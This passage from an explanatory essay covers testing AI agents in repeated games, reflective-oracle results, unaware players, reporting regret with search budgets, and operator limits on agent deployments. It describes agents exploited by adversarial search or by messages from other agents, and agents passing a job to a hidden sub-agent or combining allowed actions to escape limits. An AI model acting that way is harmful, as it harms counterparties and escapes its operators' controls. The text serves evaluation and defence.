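The proof depends on unlimited repetition. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a known deterministic program that always stops, an evaluator can find the best response by trying all 1,024 sequences of moves. In a 200-round match, the best response is still computable, but there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences, which is too many to try them all.

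Discounting later rounds also lets an evaluator find a nearly optimal response in principle. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, everything after round 44 is worth less than 1% of the highest possible total, so the evaluator can ignore it. For most tests, the practical limit is therefore the amount of computation the search requires.

### The grain of truth problem

The same difficulty affects agents that try to learn an opponent's strategy. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who assign a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using and update these probabilities as they play. The players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability.

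It is hard to choose a set of strategies that meets this condition for both players. Suppose each player believes that the other either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is fairly confident of facing tit-for-tat should cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. Neither player considered that strategy possible, so each is wrong about the other. Adding it to the set creates a new best response, which defects one round earlier.

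Even the set of all computable strategies can leave out the players' own strategies, because a best response to beliefs about all computable strategies may be uncomputable.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in 2016 that uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above a certain threshold, even if the program itself uses the oracle. To avoid contradictions, the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. The strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle include every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about strategies in this same set. Leike and colleagues also showed that agents in an unknown environment come close to a Nash equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act on it for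 a while.

No ordinary program can fully replace the oracle. A program can produce approximations that eventually stop changing, but it cannot indicate when that has happened. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the solution in 2025 to a broad class of games, including games whose rules the players don't know at first. These results show that agents can reason consistently about an enormous set of strategies that includes their own. They do not establish how long an evaluator must run a test, and the set still contains only ways of choosing among the game's existing actions.

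### Players who don't know all the moves

Players may also be unaware of some available actions. In 2006, Halpern and Rêgo developed a theory of such games, in which each player has its own version of the game at each point where it moves. A player chooses the best strategy in the version it knows and may discover new moves as the game continues. Halpern and Rêgo defined a generalised Nash equilibrium and proved that every such game has one.

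Suppose a buyer can accept or decline a deal. If she declines, she and the seller get 1 each. If she accepts, she expects the seller's agent to deliver, which would give each side 2. She doesn't know that the agent can also hand the job to a cheaper sub-agent, which would leave her with 0 and give the seller 3. She therefore accepts, the agent uses the sub-agent, and she gets 0. If she had known, she would have declined and received 1.

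Halpern and Rêgo also consider players who suspect that there are moves they don't know about. Such a player can add a "virtual move" to her version of the game, with a guess at its consequences. If the buyer thinks the agent has a trick that would leave her with 0 with probability q, accepting earns her 2(1 − q) on average, so she should accept only if q is below one-half. The theory doesn't include a method for estimating q.

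If an agent never creates a sub-agent, it may have judged that doing so would not help, or it may not have recognised the option. In the second case, a new prompt or a message from another agent could change its behaviour without any change to its code. An evaluator can test for the second case by running the same matches with and without explicitly telling the agent that it can create sub-agents.

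### Reporting regret with its limits

An evaluator who cannot find every strategy can still state exactly what the search covered. Whether a result looks perfect or flawed can depend on which alternatives are considered. When two tit-for-tat programs meet in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each has a regret of 0 if the only alternatives are always cooperating and always defecting, but a regret of 2 if the alternatives include every deterministic program for that game.

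A useful report would therefore specify the version of the agent, the rules of the game, the class of alternatives, the search method and its budget. For example, it might state that of the Python programs under 500 lines that a given language model wrote in 2,000 attempts, none gained more than 1 point a match against the agent. It should also give the margin of error on that 1 point, because the search picks the largest of many noisy estimates.

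If the evaluator draws alternatives at random, the number of attempts supports a more precise statement. Suppose a fraction f of the programs in the class would exploit the agent. The probability that N random draws miss them all is

(1 − f)ᴺ.

If 300 random draws produce no success, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that f is below 1%. But a real opponent doesn't draw at random. Very few Go players would have found the attack against KataGo by chance, yet an adversary trained to look for it found it and won almost every time.

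Evaluators can test a search by planting weaknesses for it to find. For example, they might run it against the forgiving agent that cooperates whenever its opponent apologises. If the search misses this flaw with its full budget, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. If it succeeds, it can find flaws of that kind, though perhaps not stranger ones.

Reporting how the best attack improved as the budget grew also helps. If its gain was still rising when the budget ran out, the true regret is probably higher. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the true regret is no higher, because the gain can stay constant until the search ends, as it did in the search that started from tit-for-tat.

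The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to repeat the search whenever the agent, its tools or the rules change. A better language model can also make an old search obsolete immediately, because attackers can use it too. Readers may also drop the qualifications and take "we found no profitable deviation with this budget" to mean "the agent cannot be exploited".

### Limiting the agent to what was tested

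The alternative is to change the deployment so that it resembles the test. An operator can restrict who takes part, which versions they run, what resources they have and what they are allowed to do:

| What the operator fixes | Strategies this should block | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identities, with one seat per principal | Helpers and false names | A principal registers under someone else's name |
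| Versions, with the same model, prompt and tools as in the test | Rewriting between matches | A supplier updates a model or tool without notice |
| Resources, with caps on money, computing time and number of agents | Mass copying and long searches | Several accounts pool their resources |
| Permissions, with a list of allowed actions | New commitments and sub-agents | Allowed actions combine into a forbidden one, such as hiring a helper by e-mail |

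Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction for agents that deal with unknown parties, such as customer-service agents and systems that process insurance claims. They suggest limiting an agent's tools, giving it narrow goals, and using fixed formats for anything it passes to another agent. They also recommend having testers try to break out of the restrictions. Restricting an agent this way makes it much less general.

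Restrictions can also remove good outcomes. If an operator bans binding commitments in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents lose the equilibrium in which each scores 3 and keep the one in which each scores 1. A ban can backfire in other ways, as in the markets where a regulator could exclude one model.

An operator can usually restrict only its own agents. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty on the open internet may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. The environment may also change. They cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on public servers that offer tools to AI agents, which found that the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that can use any tool on these servers may therefore have different options each month, even if its version and permissions stay fixed.

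Reid and colleagues argue that even when organisations agree on common rules, none of them can test the whole system alone, because none can accurately simulate the others' agents. They propose a shared test environment in which each organisation enters its own agents and everyone sees the results. This would fill in more of the payoff table, but the results would apply only while the participants kept using the agents they had entered.

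A hard limit on losses requires less knowledge of the other side. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the stakes with each counterparty and using "circuit breakers" that cap an agent's speed and resource use. Suppose a purchasing agent can spend at most $100 a day with any one seller and $1,000 a day in total. With only the per-seller limit, a fraudster who registers as 50 sellers could take $5,000 a day. The total limit caps the loss at $1,000 a day, whatever strategy the fraudster uses.

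A daily spending limit restores a safety value for money spent if the agent cannot change the limit and the payment system enforces it. It doesn't cover other harms, such as leaking private data or signing a contract that commits the company to later payments. Reid and colleagues note that choosing the thresholds is difficult. If the daily limit is too low, the agent can't do its job, and an attacker can stop it from working by using up the allowance.
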